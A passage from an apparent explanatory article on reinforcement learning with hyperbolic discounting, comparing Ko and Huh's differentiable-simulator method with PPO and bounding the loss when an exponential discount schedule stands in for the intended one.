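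PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, needs only sampled experience. Ko and Huh's method can also calculate how small changes affect a simulated run, so PPO's larger errors are not surprising. The first stage of their method alone is a better comparison because it has the same access to the simulator. Adding the second stage reduces the error by a factor of about 2.6 in the steering problem, 67 in the investor problem and 18 in the resource problem. The gain is smallest in the only problem with a consistent kernel, which makes sense because a single policy can be best from every starting time only if the selves agree.

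The error for the investor's portfolio is even smaller, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, but this is weak evidence about discounting because, in the standard version of this problem, the best share of wealth to hold in risky assets doesn't depend on the discount function. The error for consumption is more informative because consumption does depend on it.

The main limitation is that the method needs a differentiable simulator or learned model. This requirement is reasonable for a portfolio or a moving object, but much harder to meet for an Atari game, where a small change to the screen has no clear effect on the score. Ko and Huh also needed known solutions to measure the errors, so their benchmarks don't test how well the method works on problems that no other method can solve.

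### When an exponential approximation is good enough

In a stationary problem without a deadline, an agent that discounts exponentially does not need the date in its state, so it can pool its experience from all dates. Exponential discounting is often the better practical choice if its discount schedule is close to the intended one over the dates that matter.

Suppose we want the schedule D but train an agent with the schedule E, and every reward lies between m and M. If the agent finds the best policy for E, its loss under D is at most

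(M−m) · [|D(0) − E(0)| + |D(1) − E(1)| + |D(2) − E(2)| + …].

For a task with 20 reward dates and hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.01, the one-step factors rise only from 0.990 to 0.992. A constant factor of 0.9909 gives weights within 0.004 of the hyperbolic weights at every date. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from using the constant factor is at most about 0.05, out of a possible total of 18.3. Errors from limited experience could easily be larger.

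With k = 0.05 and 200 dates, the one-step discount factor rises from 0.952 to 0.995, so no constant factor fits both early and late dates well. An exponential agent may still do well if the important rewards arrive within a narrow range of dates, or if the same policy is best under both discount schedules.

Whether a discount schedule can be replaced also depends on why it was chosen. Designers often choose a discount factor to make learning more stable, because distant rewards are noisy and hard to predict. Moghimi and colleagues accept that exponential discounting is adequate when learning a long task needs stabilisation. A hyperbolic schedule makes learning harder to stabilise because its one-step factors approach 1. But if the weights come from bond prices, a known survival risk or a person's stated preferences, they are part of the problem definition, and replacing them to make learning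 easier can change which policy is best.
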